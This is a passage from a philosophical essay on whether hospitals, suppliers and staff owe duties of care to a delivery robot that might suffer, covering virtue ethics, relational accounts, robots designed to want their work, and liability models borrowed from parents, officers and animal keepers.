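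Flattery concludes that people must not treat robots badly, but not that they must actively care for them. Kant went slightly further and counted gratitude for the long service of a horse or dog indirectly among people's duties. Staff might have a similar duty to a robot that pleaded to be charged, if ignoring its pleas would harden them. They could fulfill that duty by charging the robot, but the supplier could also remove the duty with an update that stopped the pleading.

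### Cruelty without a victim

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, wants to criticise the porter without predicting what he will do next. People have argued for decades about whether violent films, games and pornography influence behaviour, and Sparrow expects Kant's argument to persuade only those who already think that they influence it.

Sparrow turns to virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that centres on a person's character. Virtues and vices consist partly of characteristic thoughts, feelings and fantasies, so someone who enjoys "torturing" a robot is showing cruelty even if he never hurts a person or an animal. Sparrow imagines a man with two robot butlers, one white and one black, who is polite to the white one but swears at the black one and beats it. Many people would call this racist and wrong without asking how he treats other people.

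Sparrow sees nothing admirable in being kind to a robot, such as by patting a robot dog every day, giving it "treats" and taking it for "walks". He has not tested how many people agree, but says that audiences at his talks often do.

One of his explanations is that failure affects virtue and vice differently. An incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, while a hopelessly incompetent attempt to help makes people doubt that the helper meant it. His other explanation is that virtue requires what Aristotle called practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. A wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Cruelty does not require this wisdom, so it can be real even when its target feels nothing.

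The comparison with attempted murder is not very convincing. Someone who attempts murder and fails believes that he has a victim, but the porter knows the robot feels nothing and isn't trying to cause it pain. Sparrow's point about fantasy is stronger, because the porter may enjoy acting out cruelty, but it limits the charge to people who do enjoy it. In 2015 the robotics company Boston Dynamics released a video in which a man kicked its robot dog, Spot, to show how well it kept its balance. Many viewers felt sorry for Spot, but a man who kicks a robot to test it need not be cruel, and a nurse who shoves the delivery robot aside in an emergency is not cruel either.

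Sparrow allows that some responses to robots reflect well on people. Someone who winces when Spot is kicked may be concerned for real dogs, and someone who reasonably mistook a robot for a dog could show it genuine kindness. Otherwise, he thinks acting out kindness to a robot is at best morally neutral. On his account, the porter ought to stop but doesn't owe this to the robot, and nobody has any reason to make the robot comfortable.

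### The virtuous servant owner

Some writers on virtue think people should do more than avoid cruelty to robots. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald argue that abusing a robot cultivates vices in the abuser, just as abusing a person does. They also warn that the more independently a humanlike robot behaves, the more its owner will seem to own a slave.

Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, accepts the comparison and asks how a good master would behave. He takes his answer from the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides. According to Maimonides, the law allowed an owner to work a heathen slave relentlessly, but virtue and wisdom required much better treatment. The owner should share every dish with his slaves and feed them before he ate. He should speak to them calmly, listen to their complaints, and not disgrace them by word or deed.

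Navon applies Maimonides's model of how a master should treat slaves to what he calls "mindless humanoids", human-like robots with no consciousness. He does not defend human slavery in any form. Some of Maimonides's reasons for treating slaves well apply only to humans, such as the reminder that master and slave were both formed in the womb. Others concern the master's own character and do not depend on the servant's moral worth, so Navon can extend them to robots. He thinks that owners should say "please" and "thank you" to a robot and never shout at it or hit it.

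The duty Navon describes is to act well, not just to avoid acting badly, but it isn't a duty of care. He keeps the rules about the master's manners and sets aside the rules about food, which deal most directly with a servant's welfare, because a robot doesn't eat.

Sparrow would deny that thanking a robot shows any virtue. Navon can reply that people become virtuous by practice, and Sparrow accepts that if being "kind" to robots made people kinder to beings who can benefit, there would be a case for designing robots to encourage such kindness. The duty of courtesy then depends on evidence about whether habits formed with robots carry over to the treatment of others, much as Kant's argument does.

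The history of slavery gives some reason to worry about how commanding robots might affect people's character. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery, described a mistress who was tender-hearted when he arrived and became fierce once she took up the role of slaveholder. Navon attributes the change to her belief that she had to treat him as property and force him to obey. An obedient machine would never have to be forced. But a person who gives orders all day and never hears a refusal might become domineering without using force, and it is not obvious that saying "please" would prevent this.

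Navon also wants owners to remember that their relationship with the robot isn't real, and he thinks the word "servant", or better still "slave", will remind them. If the robot were a person, they would be slaveholders, and he thinks this idea is so repugnant that it should remind them they are dealing with a machine. He rejects the philosopher Jordan Wales's proposal that people redirect their empathy towards the real people whose behaviour shaped the robot's personality, because nobody could keep this up in everyday life. The same objection seems to apply to Navon's own proposal, since a nurse on a night shift is no more likely to keep thinking about slavery than about those people.

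Navon would program robots to object calmly when their owners abuse them, because a good master listens to complaints. Flattery's principle conflicts with this, since a robot that protests seems more sentient than one that doesn't. The protests might restrain the porter, but if he ignored them, he would be practising what Kant's argument warns against.

### Status through relationships

On all the views so far, a robot that feels nothing has no moral status, and people should treat it decently for other reasons. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel deny that moral status depends on properties such as feeling. As Flattery explains, they object that philosophers cannot agree on which properties give a being moral status, or even on what words like "consciousness" mean, and that no one can be certain which beings have these properties. They propose that a being has moral status because of its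 relationships with others and the way they respond to one another.

Coeckelbergh, in *Towards a social-relational approach*, argues that humans and robots are both "relational entities", whose identity depends on their relations with others, so living with intelligent robots somewhat changes who people are. On this view, a robot's status comes from the life it shares with people, and people can owe duties to the robot itself.

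Coeckelbergh and Gunkel both criticise the Kantian argument because it protects robots only for the sake of humans. Flattery replies that they assume what they need to prove, since a robot without moral status is not the sort of "other" whom people could wrong by using it for their own ends. He is right that their criticism does not refute the argument, but his reply does not show that their relational view is false.

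Jecker's *Can we wrong a robot?* also takes a relational approach. In the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, she describes robots that read stories to older people in care homes and lead them in exercises. She contrasts Western attitudes with Shinto, a Japanese belief system in which spirits or gods inhabit all things, including robots. Shinto is a rather awkward example for a relational account, because if a spirit inhabits a robot, people should respect the robot for what is in it, whether or not they have any relationship with it.

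The main objection to relational accounts is that they make moral status depend on human attitudes. Suppose the nurses on one ward greet the delivery robot by name, while those on the next treat it as a trolley. On a simple relational view, the robot would gain or lose status as it moved between wards. This may not trouble someone who thinks of a robot's status as a kind of courtesy, but the same implication is much worse for people. *Dangerous liaisons* describes philosophers who derive human moral status from the practices through which people come to respect and value each other. Frederick Douglass's mistress learned from the practices around him to regard him as property, but that belief was false, and the practices did not lower his moral status.

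A defender of the account could answer that moral status depends on the relationships people ought to have, not the ones they do have. This gives the right result for Douglass, because his mistress ought to have respected him. But the defender then has to explain why she ought to have, and why nobody owes a trolley the same respect. The obvious explanations appeal to what Douglass could think and feel, and the account was meant to explain moral status without relying on those abilities.

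Uncertainty about other minds does not support the view that a robot's moral status depends on how people treat it. Doctors may be unsure whether a patient has broken her wrist, but whether it is broken doesn't depend on how they treat her. If nobody can tell whether a robot is sentient, that is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether sentience is what gives a being moral status.

### Duties that come from a valuable relationship

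People owe their friends and families things they do not owe strangers. Philosophers call these associative duties because they arise from a relationship. Jörg Löschke, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, extended the idea to robots at the 2024 Robophilosophy conference in Aarhus, whose proceedings appeared as *Social Robots with AI*. According to his abstract in Aarhus University's *Responsibility and Moral Standing*, a person who has a valuable relationship with a robot can have duties to the robot because of that relationship's value, even if the robot lacks full moral standing.

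Löschke argues that valuable relationships give rise to duties between those who have them, and that some relationships between people and robots are valuable. Human attitudes alone cannot make a relationship valuable, since people can be mistaken about its value. Someone devoted to a manipulative friend, for example, may think the friendship is wonderful. Löschke can therefore deny that a robot acquires moral claims whenever somebody becomes fond of it, which gives his account an advantage over a simple relational account.

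He holds that a relationship with a robot must meet certain conditions to be valuable, though his abstract does not list them. The debate about friendship suggests some possible conditions. Helen Ryland reports that critics of human–robot friendship usually start from Aristotle's view that a friend must meet certain conditions, and think no robot can meet them. They add that such friendships are deceptive and might lead people to prefer "perfect" robots and to exploit or exclude other humans. Ryland defends human–robot friendship against these criticisms. Hornsby (2026) argues that "quasi-friendships" with robots may have significant value for some people but are worth less than human friendships and have no place in an ideal life.

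If Löschke required the robot to care about the person in return, a robot that feels nothing could not qualify. A weaker condition might be that the relationship is good for the person, involves no deception and does not displace human company. Suppose that a long-stay patient looks forward to the delivery robot's visits, knows that it is a machine and talks to the nurses about it. That relationship would plausibly meet the weaker condition.

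If a patient's relationship with a robot is valuable because of what it does for the patient, it is hard to see why anyone should owe a duty to the robot. A pianist's lifelong relationship with her piano may enrich her life, and she might have good reason not to let the piano rot, but she would not wrong it if she did. To explain a duty owed to the robot, Löschke would need to show either that a being with no feelings or interests can have some moral standing or that people can owe duties to a thing that has none, and appealing to the value of the relationship does not establish either claim.

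If he could show this, his account would come closer than the others to requiring active care. Friends do more than avoid harming each other, and people who value a relationship usually try to keep it going. Flattery mentions soldiers who became attached to their service robots and wanted damaged ones repaired rather than replaced. An associative duty might require the soldiers to seek that repair.

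An associative duty would fall on the soldiers, however, and not necessarily on the army. In the hospital, it would fall on the patient who looks forward to the robot's visits, and perhaps on a nurse who has worked beside the robot for years. The management that leased the robot may never have seen it. An associative duty also could not exist on the robot's first day at work, before anyone had formed a relationship with it, whereas step 2 gives the deployer a duty as soon as the deployer takes on the role.

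None of these accounts establishes a duty to care for the well-being of a robot that has none. Kant's and Sparrow's arguments give reasons not to abuse robots, and Navon's adds a reason to be courteous, but people do not owe these things to the robot. The relational and associative accounts are meant to establish duties owed to it. Even if they succeed, the most they could require for a robot that feels nothing and wants nothing is respect, loyalty or repair, and repairing such a robot would not make it better off. So Step 2 still requires a robot for which things can go well or badly.

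## Duties that come from making, owning and using a robot

Suppose the delivery robot has feelings and becomes frustrated when it is stuck behind a jammed door. Everyone in the building then has a reason not to torment it, including a visitor who has never seen it before. But step 2 gives the hospital a further duty, just as a dog's owner must feed the dog as well as not kick it, while a passer-by must only not kick it. For step 2 to hold, something about the hospital's position must make it relevantly like the dog's owner.

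Some duties to robots would fall on owners and strangers alike. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) imagines a household robot that can give reasons for what it does. When its owner asks why it left the dishes, it explains that its joints are starting to rust and that a mechanic told it to stay away from water. Hooker thinks that, as long as the robot behaves properly, its owner may not throw it away because he wants a new one, or lock it in a closet against its will while he is on holiday. But a burglar who locked it in the closet would violate its autonomy just as much. Hooker bases the duty on the robot's ability to act for reasons, and he doubts that machines are similar enough to sentient beings for people to have duties to promote their welfare, so his argument gives the hospital no duty of care.

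### Having made the robot

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who created an AI with a mind like a human being's would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. Their relationship to it as creators would make them responsible for its welfare. They would have to support it, or at least send it into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, and they would have to avoid giving it features that doomed it to pointless misery.

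Someone might think that the robot owes its maker, rather than the reverse, because the maker gave it existence. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its builder decides to spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. People sometimes defend eating humanely raised meat in a similar way, arguing that a steer has a happy life and would never have lived if the rancher had not planned to kill it.

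Schwitzgebel and Garza are unsure about the steer, but they reject the argument for an AI with a human-like mind. They compare the builder to an imagined couple, Ana and Vijay, who have a son, give him eight happy years, and then kill him painlessly because they would rather spend their money on a boat. Ana and Vijay would not have had a child if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen. That clearly doesn't excuse the killing, because giving a child life does not entitle parents to end it.

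A delivery robot that gets frustrated at doors probably has more in common with the steer than with the boy, so the example doesn't settle what its maker owes it. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel (2024), in *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, also discuss artificial life that deserves the kind of consideration people give to animals, and suggest that its creators may have special obligations like those of an owner to a pet or a parent to a child. The pet is the better comparison for the delivery robot, but very few people create their pets, and an owner's duties to a dog come from having taken it home.

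The case of fertility doctors raises a similar doubt. They help to create many children without having to raise any of them, presumably because the parents have agreed to do so. Creation may matter mostly because what is created would usually be helpless if its creator abandoned it. However, only makers are responsible for what the robot is like. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that a maker might be able to set an AI's basic level of happiness. A hospital that later leases the robot doesn't have that choice.

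The hospital is most like a creator if the supplier builds robots only to order, because the robot then exists at the hospital's request. Schwitzgebel and Garza think "similar burdens" fall on people who buy and launch an AI, or who adopt one from a previous caretaker. This would cover a hospital that switches on a new robot, and probably one that takes over another hospital's old robot. But switching a robot on isn't the same as making it, so these burdens need some other explanation.

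### Having power over it

A hospital robot can't charge itself if someone parks a bed in front of its charging point, and it can't call a technician or leave the building, so its welfare depends on the hospital from day to day. Plausibly, people owe extra care to beings whose welfare depends on them. This principle applies whether the hospital buys or leases the robot.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's comparisons suggest that this duty grows with power. They think an AI's maker is most like a parent when the AI could not survive without the maker's support. Someone who ran a simulated world of conscious beings would have far more power than a parent, because he could cause disasters, revive the dead or return the whole world to an earlier saved point. The inhabitants might reasonably call him a god, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think he would have a god's obligations, probably including preventing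 needless suffering in his world. A hospital's power extends only to one building, but there it decides where the robot goes, when it rests and whether anyone comes to free it.

If dependence alone created a continuing duty of care, too many people would have one. A visitor who hears a hospital robot bumping against a door at night may be the only person who can help it. He ought to open the door, but he isn't responsible for helping if the robot gets stuck again the next night, when he is at home. The hospital does have a continuing duty, because it controls the building and made the robot dependent by putting it where only people can open the doors. A kidnapper has to feed his captive for much the same reason, even though he never agreed to look after anyone.

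The philosopher Hans Jonas thought technology had given people enough power to make the earth uninhabitable, and he called for an ethics of responsibility to counterbalance that power. *On What Grounds Might We Have Moral Obligations to Robots?*, a 2018 sketch by one of his former students, applies his ideas to machines. It argues that people have duties to social robots because people have duties to one another, human life has become inseparable from the technological world, and social robots are an increasingly important part of that world. But power stations are also an important part of the technological world, and people have no duties to them. Even if the argument worked, it would give the visitor the same duty to the robot as the hospital has.

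### Profiting from its work

The hospital gets deliveries at all hours and pays the robot nothing, so it may owe the robot care in return. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that in most cases employment is too weak a model for what people would owe an AI. They think it could suit an AI that was able to get by on its own and took the job willingly, but the delivery robot can't manage alone, and nobody asked whether it wanted the job.

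Benefiting from the robot's work does not by itself create a duty of care. If it did, the supplier who collects the rent and the patients who receive the deliveries would have one too, yet patients do not have to contribute to a new battery.

The hospital could also pay off a debt for work. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the robot saves the hospital £14,000 a year after the cost of the lease, and that the robot's fair share is half. Once the hospital has spent £7,000 on softer bumpers and quieter routes, it has paid its debt for the year. A principle of fair exchange would then let it leave the robot behind a jammed door all weekend, but a duty of care would not. Under fair exchange, the hospital would also owe nothing to a robot that broke down on its first morning, before it had delivered anything.

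The benefit a hospital has received from a robot matters more when the robot is retired. If the robot has worked on the wards for eight years, scrapping it on the day a cheaper model arrives seems ungrateful as well as harsh. Long service could therefore add to what the hospital owes the robot, if the hospital already has a duty of care for some other reason.

### Taking charge of it

The lease might require the hospital to keep the robot charged and free it when it gets stuck. By signing, the hospital accepts those tasks, much as Hart's two mountaineers accept responsibility for the food and the maps. But the hospital makes this promise to the supplier, so the supplier has a complaint if the hospital breaks it. It is less clear that the robot has one too.

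If a hospital promises a robot's supplier that its staff will check on the robot at night, it might owe a duty to the robot as well as to the supplier. A babysitter makes her promise to the parents, but if she goes home early she wrongs the baby too, because the parents went out relying on her and left the baby without their protection. Similarly, the supplier may send nobody to check on the robot because the hospital has said that its staff will do it. The comparison assumes that the supplier would otherwise have had to look after the robot, so the maker's duties help to explain the user's.

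The hospital couldn't escape its duties by crossing out the clause. A man who takes a puppy home and announces that he accepts no duties towards it still has to feed it, because he took control of it knowing that it would need food and that nobody else would provide any. If the hospital knew, or should have known, that its robot could suffer, it took charge of the robot in the same way. The best case for step 2 rests on both having power over a dependent being and having chosen to take that power. Both apply to a hospital that leases its robot, at least until the lease ends and someone else takes over.

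The nurse has taken charge of the robot for only one errand. She shouldn't send it down a corridor she knows is flooded, and if she finds it stuck, she should free it or tell someone. She doesn't have to arrange its repairs or its rest. Step 2 covers deployers in general, so it needs to allow for some having much smaller duties than others.

### Dividing the duties

The supplier and the hospital can change different things about the robot's life, and it makes little sense to give either a duty to change something it cannot.

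| What affects the robot | What the supplier can change | What the hospital can change |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | What the robot enjoys or minds, and how strongly | Very little, except by choosing another model |
| Workload | Built-in limits, and whether the robot can pause or give up a task | The number and timing of deliveries |
| Exposure to damage | Sensors and padding, and whether damage hurts | Routes, floors, and how staff treat the robot |
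| Repair | Spare parts and software updates | How soon someone notices a fault and reports it |
| Retirement | Whether it saves the robot's memory or finds it other work | When the lease ends, and what the hospital asks for first |

Some problems need action from both the supplier and the hospital. If standby would relieve the robot's frustration at night, the supplier has to fit a standby switch and the hospital has to use it. The hospital should also mend the door. If the supplier never fitted a switch, the hospital may have to send a porter round at midnight, or choose a different robot when the lease runs out. The hospital can fairly complain that the supplier has left it with extra work, but it still has to free the robot.

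The staff also need to know when something is wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose that makers design AIs so that ordinary users react to them in ways that fit their real moral status. They imagine that Honda's robot ASIMO and a human stranger both fall overboard, and a passenger rescues ASIMO instead of the stranger because it pleads convincingly. The hospital might make the opposite mistake and neglect a plain metal box that suffered without showing it. If the supplier knew that the robot suffered and gave the staff no sign of it, the supplier would deserve most of the blame for their neglect.

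How bad it is to scrap the robot may depend on whether the supplier has a copy. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five almost identical beings, one of which dies ten minutes later. That death seems less tragic than the death of a unique being. If the supplier can move the robot's memory into a new body, scrapping the old body may also matter less. The hospital can't make the copy itself, but it can ask what will happen to the robot before signing the lease.

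Both parties may be unsure whether the robot has feelings. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, recommend that makers avoid creating AIs when it is unclear whether the AIs would deserve the same consideration as humans. This would prevent people from giving AIs too little consideration or too much, as they would if they let five people die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to feel nothing. The policy puts the whole burden on developers.

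A precaution built into a robot that is already at work may require its users' cooperation. Suppose the supplier lets the robot give up on a delivery after ten minutes at a blocked door, in case being stuck is unpleasant for it. The ward must then put up with late linen, and the precaution fails if the hospital turns the feature off. Saving the robot's memory at the end of its service would require much less of the hospital, perhaps only returning the machine without wiping it.

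### Robots built to want their work

The supplier might avoid many of these problems by changing what the robot wants. A robot that loved long shifts and didn't mind jammed doors would need very little from the hospital. But building a being to suit other people's convenience might itself be wrong.

Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends robot servitude even for robots that are full persons. He argues that slaves must work against their will, whereas these robots would want to do jobs that people find unpleasant. He has in mind robots that want the work from the start, and thinks changing an existing person's desires is clearly wrong. He compares the robots to retrievers, which people bred to enjoy fetching, and says it would be unkind to stop them. He sees no reason why a much more intelligent retriever couldn't still love to fetch.

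In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes people out of flesh or metal with whatever built-in desires the user selects. One button makes a person much like anyone else, which seems no worse than fertility treatment. The next makes someone who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Evolution might one day produce such a person, and the machine could make an exact duplicate. Petersen argues that if the evolved person is free, the duplicate must be free too. He says the same about a person designed to love helping others, and sees no reason why the argument should not also apply to one designed to love doing laundry.

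Petersen considers the objection that it seems wrong to give someone a life as limited as a laundry robot's. He replies that the robot might try Shakespeare and still prefer laundry. Even if a sculptor's life is better, the laundry robot can't complain that its makers should have made it a sculptor, because the sculptor would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen allows that making the laundry robot instead of the sculptor may be wrong, but he thinks making both is permissible, since otherwise adding a dolphin to the world would seem wrong too.

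Petersen admits that this reasoning can lead to what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If adding worthwhile lives never makes the world worse, then with a few further steps it seems that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Petersen doesn't know how to avoid this conclusion, and thinks every position in this area has implications that are hard to accept.

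On Petersen's view, people would have duties to robots that want to serve them. If nudity became fashionable and the laundry ran out, people would have to dirty some clothes just to give the laundry robot work. By the same reasoning, a hospital that replaced a delivery robot that wanted its work with pneumatic tubes would have to send the robot round the wards with empty boxes. If the robot reasoned its way out of wanting the work, forcing it to continue would be slavery. Petersen also thinks that nobody can own a person, and that switching off a robot with no work left raises the same questions as euthanasia. So by making a robot that wants to work, the supplier could spare the hospital the duty to give it rest, but the hospital might then have to keep finding it work.

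Schwitzgebel and Garza reply with several examples. One is a talking cow, borrowed from the novelist Douglas Adams, that wants diners to eat it. They accept that the cow may be perfectly happy, but object that it has the mind of a person and is the diners' equal, yet values its life less than their dinner. They blame its creators, and propose that anyone who builds an AI with the moral status of a human should give it a proper sense of its own worth. In another example, a robot butler would gladly burn off his legs to make his owner smile. He also adopts all his owner's opinions, so if the owner changed his mind for no reason, the butler would have to do the same.

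Schwitzgebel and Garza's hardest case is a conscious space probe that wakes up already longing to dive into the sun for science, and dies happily three days later. The probe isn't servile, and a human scientist might think the mission worth dying for. They compare it with a second probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school and eventually chooses the same mission. By the end, the two probes could be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the second chose more freely, because it had time to consider other ways of living. They conclude that an AI able to reflect on its values should have a real opportunity to change them.

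Petersen's argument about duplicates implies that the two probes are equally free, since they differ only in how they came to want the mission. Schwitzgebel and Garza's example makes this hard to believe. Petersen could still accept most of what they ask for, because his robots can reflect on their desires and stop working. But he would also allow designers to make the desire to work as hard to give up as the desire for food or sex is for humans, which would leave a robot rather little freedom to change its mind.

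The two sides also agree about some of the worst cases. Petersen thinks it would be wrong to design people who crave dangerous tasks, and probably wrong to create the cow. His laundry robot, by contrast, loves clean clothes and need not think its owner matters more than itself. On either view, the supplier should not build a robot with a human-like mind that would happily wreck itself to save a nurse a short walk.

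Other critics object to willing servants more generally. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that it is unethical to program artificial agents with human-level intelligence to be obedient servants. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales thinks that designing AIs to want to do good would also impair their autonomy, and compares such beings to hammers in the hands of morality. This is a problem for Petersen's gradual argument, which treats the person who loves helping others as one of the easier cases.

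Navon's rules for a virtuous servant owner applied only to robots without minds. In *The Moral Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he asks whether people may create a robot with human-level consciousness to serve them and, if not, whether they may create one as a child, friend or partner. He rejects creating one to serve because he agrees with Maimonides that the highest good is to develop one's intellect and moral character. He argues that every conscious being should be free to pursue this good, and that programming a robot to do people's chores would make its life meaningless. Petersen suggests that a laundry robot might turn to Shakespeare or Mahler once it had done enough washing. Navon's objection is much stronger against a robot that has no time for, or no interest in, anything except work.

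Navon also answers no to the second question. He bases his answer on a story in the Talmud about an artificial man, an early version of the golem of Jewish legend, and concludes that Jewish law forbids creating conscious humanoids for any purpose. He hopes readers who don't accept the Talmud's authority will consider the argument on its philosophical merits.

The delivery robot is not a humanoid, and it may have feelings without being able to reflect on its values. If so, it would be more like the retriever than the laundry robot. Schwitzgebel and Garza would still be uneasy about building it. They recommend that makers who give an AI less than a human ability to reflect also leave out pleasure, pain and conscious thought, so that its moral status is clear. The hospital can consider this when it chooses its next robot, but it has to look after the one it has, even if the supplier should never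 have built it.

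## Parents, officers, animal keepers, masters and trustees as models

A hospital that had to look after a robot able to suffer would be in a position similar to that of a parent with a child, an officer with soldiers or an owner with a dog. Most of these people must also answer for some of the harm their dependants do, and step 3 of the argument about deployers assumes that deployers must do the same for their robots. But the law has different rules for different guardians, and a rule that is fair to a parent may not suit a hospital.

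Under a fault rule, a guardian pays only if they supervised carelessly, while under strict liability the guardian pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. Under vicarious liability, a bus company pays for its driver's carelessness even if it chose and trained the driver well. Suppose the hospital had serviced its delivery robot, trained its staff and had no warning before the robot knocked down the visitor. The visitor would probably get nothing from the hospital under a fault rule, but under strict liability the hospital would have to pay for the broken wrist.

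### Parents

Parents owe a child food, shelter and affection, and an upbringing that prepares the child to live without them. Whether they must also pay for a neighbour's window that the child breaks depends on where they live. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) describes parents as liable even if they did everything they could to prevent the damage. Pagallo (2011), who considers several legal comparisons for robots, says that parents typically escape liability by proving that they could not have prevented what the child did. English and American courts generally start from a rule that favours parents more than either of these, under which the victim has to show that the parents were careless, for instance because they left an air rifle where a ten-year-old could reach it.

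The accounts differ partly because legal systems do, and one system may have different rules for different ages. Under the Dutch Civil Code, parents are liable for the wrongful acts of a child under 14, however carefully they supervised. If the child is 14 or 15, the parents can avoid liability by showing that they were not to blame for failing to prevent the act. From 16, only the child is liable unless the parents were themselves at fault. Custers and colleagues explain the strict rule for children under 14 as a way to ensure that somebody is liable when the child who caused the damage is too young to be.

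Parents' responsibility shrinks as they lose control over the child and the child comes to understand more. Sparrow relies on this when he argues that holding programmers responsible for an autonomous machine would be like holding parents responsible for children who have left their care. But parents stop having to answer for their daughter's driving largely because she can now answer for it herself, and the law releases them at roughly the age when she can. A robot that has left the factory still can't answer for anything. Sparrow accepts this, since he thinks nobody is responsible for what such a machine does, but it means the comparison with parents supports his argument less than it seems to.

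A robot can also become more capable without becoming more mature. After six months, the delivery robot may have mapped every corridor and take corners faster, but it has learned nothing about why people shouldn't be hurt. If its accident rate fell, the hospital could reasonably watch it less closely, much as a factory inspects a reliable machine less often. But the robot would be no readier to take responsibility for the accidents that remained. An update from the supplier could also suddenly replace everything it had learned.

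Parents let a child take some risks, such as walking to school alone, because children need practice at making decisions. The hospital might let its robot explore new corridors, but only to get the linen delivered sooner, which is a weaker reason for exposing visitors to risk. A court that applied the negligent supervision rule to the accident would have to ask whether the hospital should have allowed exploration only when the corridors were empty, whereas a court that applied the Dutch rule for young children would not. Both rules are about children, so a legislature can't choose between them by comparing the robot to a child.

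### Officers

An army officer, like Hart's ship's captain, is responsible for the safety of people who have to follow orders. Officers are supposed to see that their soldiers have food, rest, training and working equipment. Unlike parents, they may also order the people in their care into mortal danger. Some of the duty of care falls on the state, which buys the equipment. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court allowed relatives of soldiers killed in Iraq to pursue claims against the Ministry of Defence over equipment and training.

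Under the doctrine of command responsibility, officers can be guilty because of crimes their soldiers commit. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, applies it to commanders with effective control of their forces. A commander is responsible if he knew or should have known about the crimes, failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent them or report them for prosecution, and so failed to control his forces properly. The rule requires fault, so a commander is not guilty just because a soldier under his command has murdered a prisoner. If he is at fault, he may be guilty of something as grave as a massacre.

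Command responsibility is difficult to apply to a robot, because the doctrine assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. Pagallo explains that lawyers generally exclude robots from criminal responsibility because robots lack intentions and consciousness. A commander also can't send a robot for trial, though he can still prevent harm. If he learned that a weapon was mistaking surrendering soldiers for attackers and kept using it, he would plainly be at fault. But a prosecutor could accuse him of recklessness with a weapon, as with a faulty missile, without describing the robot as his subordinate.

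Sparrow thinks a robot weapon is more like a child soldier than an adult one. Children can make a wide range of decisions, so the officer who sends them into battle doesn't control what they do. But they don't fully understand the moral importance of killing, or the connection between a crime and its punishment, so it would be wrong to punish them. Sparrow thinks the officer lacks control even when the child is reliable. He observes that a child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. The child will probably kill the right person, but might not, and he thinks this possibility comes with any ability to make decisions. When child armies fought in Angola and Liberia, he says, nobody was in control, and civilians died without anyone being responsible for their deaths.

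That conclusion is hard to accept. International law makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight, and in 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of doing so. If a commander gave rifles to ten-year-olds, most people would also blame him for the killings that followed. Sparrow could reply that the commander is to blame for arming the children but not for each death, since he didn't choose the victims. But one of the main reasons it was wrong to arm the children is that such deaths were likely, so it seems odd to excuse him when the deaths happen.

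This objection works less well for the delivery robot. Giving a child a rifle is wrong even if the child never fires it, but it isn't wrong to send a well-tested robot to deliver clean sheets to a ward. If deploying the robot isn't wrong, we can't blame the hospital for the broken wrist in the way we blame the commander for the killings.

Sparrow notes that people often pretend there is nothing between a tool and a responsible agent. They treat anything in between as a tool and hold the officer responsible, which he thinks may be unfair to the officer. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with him that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the robots do.

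An officer who freely agreed to this would have less reason to complain of unfairness. Still, the proposal is more convincing about answerability than about blame. His agreement could oblige him to explain a killing, apologise for it or resign, but it is harder to see how it could make him guilty of a decision that the machine made. The proposal also doesn't require him to owe the robot anything, since his commitment is to the people it might harm and to the army that uses it.

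### Animal keepers

Many countries require people who keep animals to feed them and protect them from unnecessary suffering. Keepers may also have to pay for damage their animals cause. Danaher's *Are robots like animals?* (2019) gives the example of someone who loses their grip on a horse while leading it through a village, and the horse runs wild through the farmers' market. Even the best trainer can't control a horse all the time, but legal systems commonly make the owner liable, strictly or for negligence.

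Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be liable for supervising it negligently, much as the owner of a domesticated animal is. According to Danaher, they are the foremost proponents of this "Robots as Animals" framework. The comparison is attractive because it doesn't require the robot to be a moral agent, just as an animal's owner can be liable whether or not the animal meant to cause harm.

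Actual animal law is often stricter than negligence, and it varies by animal. In England, anyone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the harm it does, because tigers are classed as a dangerous species. The keeper of a dog or a horse is strictly liable only in narrower circumstances, roughly when the keeper knew of a trait that made the animal dangerous. German law distinguishes between pets and working animals. If a pet dog bites someone, its owner is strictly liable, but a farmer whose sheepdog does the same can escape liability by showing that he supervised it carefully. If the delivery robot were an animal, it would be a working one, so in Germany the hospital would have a defence that a family with a robot pet would not.

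In a 2010 paper, Kelley, Schaerer and colleagues also divided robots into dangerous and safe ones. They took the idea from the treatment of dangerous dogs and suggested that bans or restrictions might be appropriate for dangerous robots. This seems sensible for a robot with a circular saw, but a robot can move from one class to the other much more easily than a dog. The delivery robot might be safe while it carries pillows and dangerous while it carries acid, and an update that doubled its top speed could make every robot of that model more dangerous on the same day. A regulator would have to consider each robot's software and work as well as its model.

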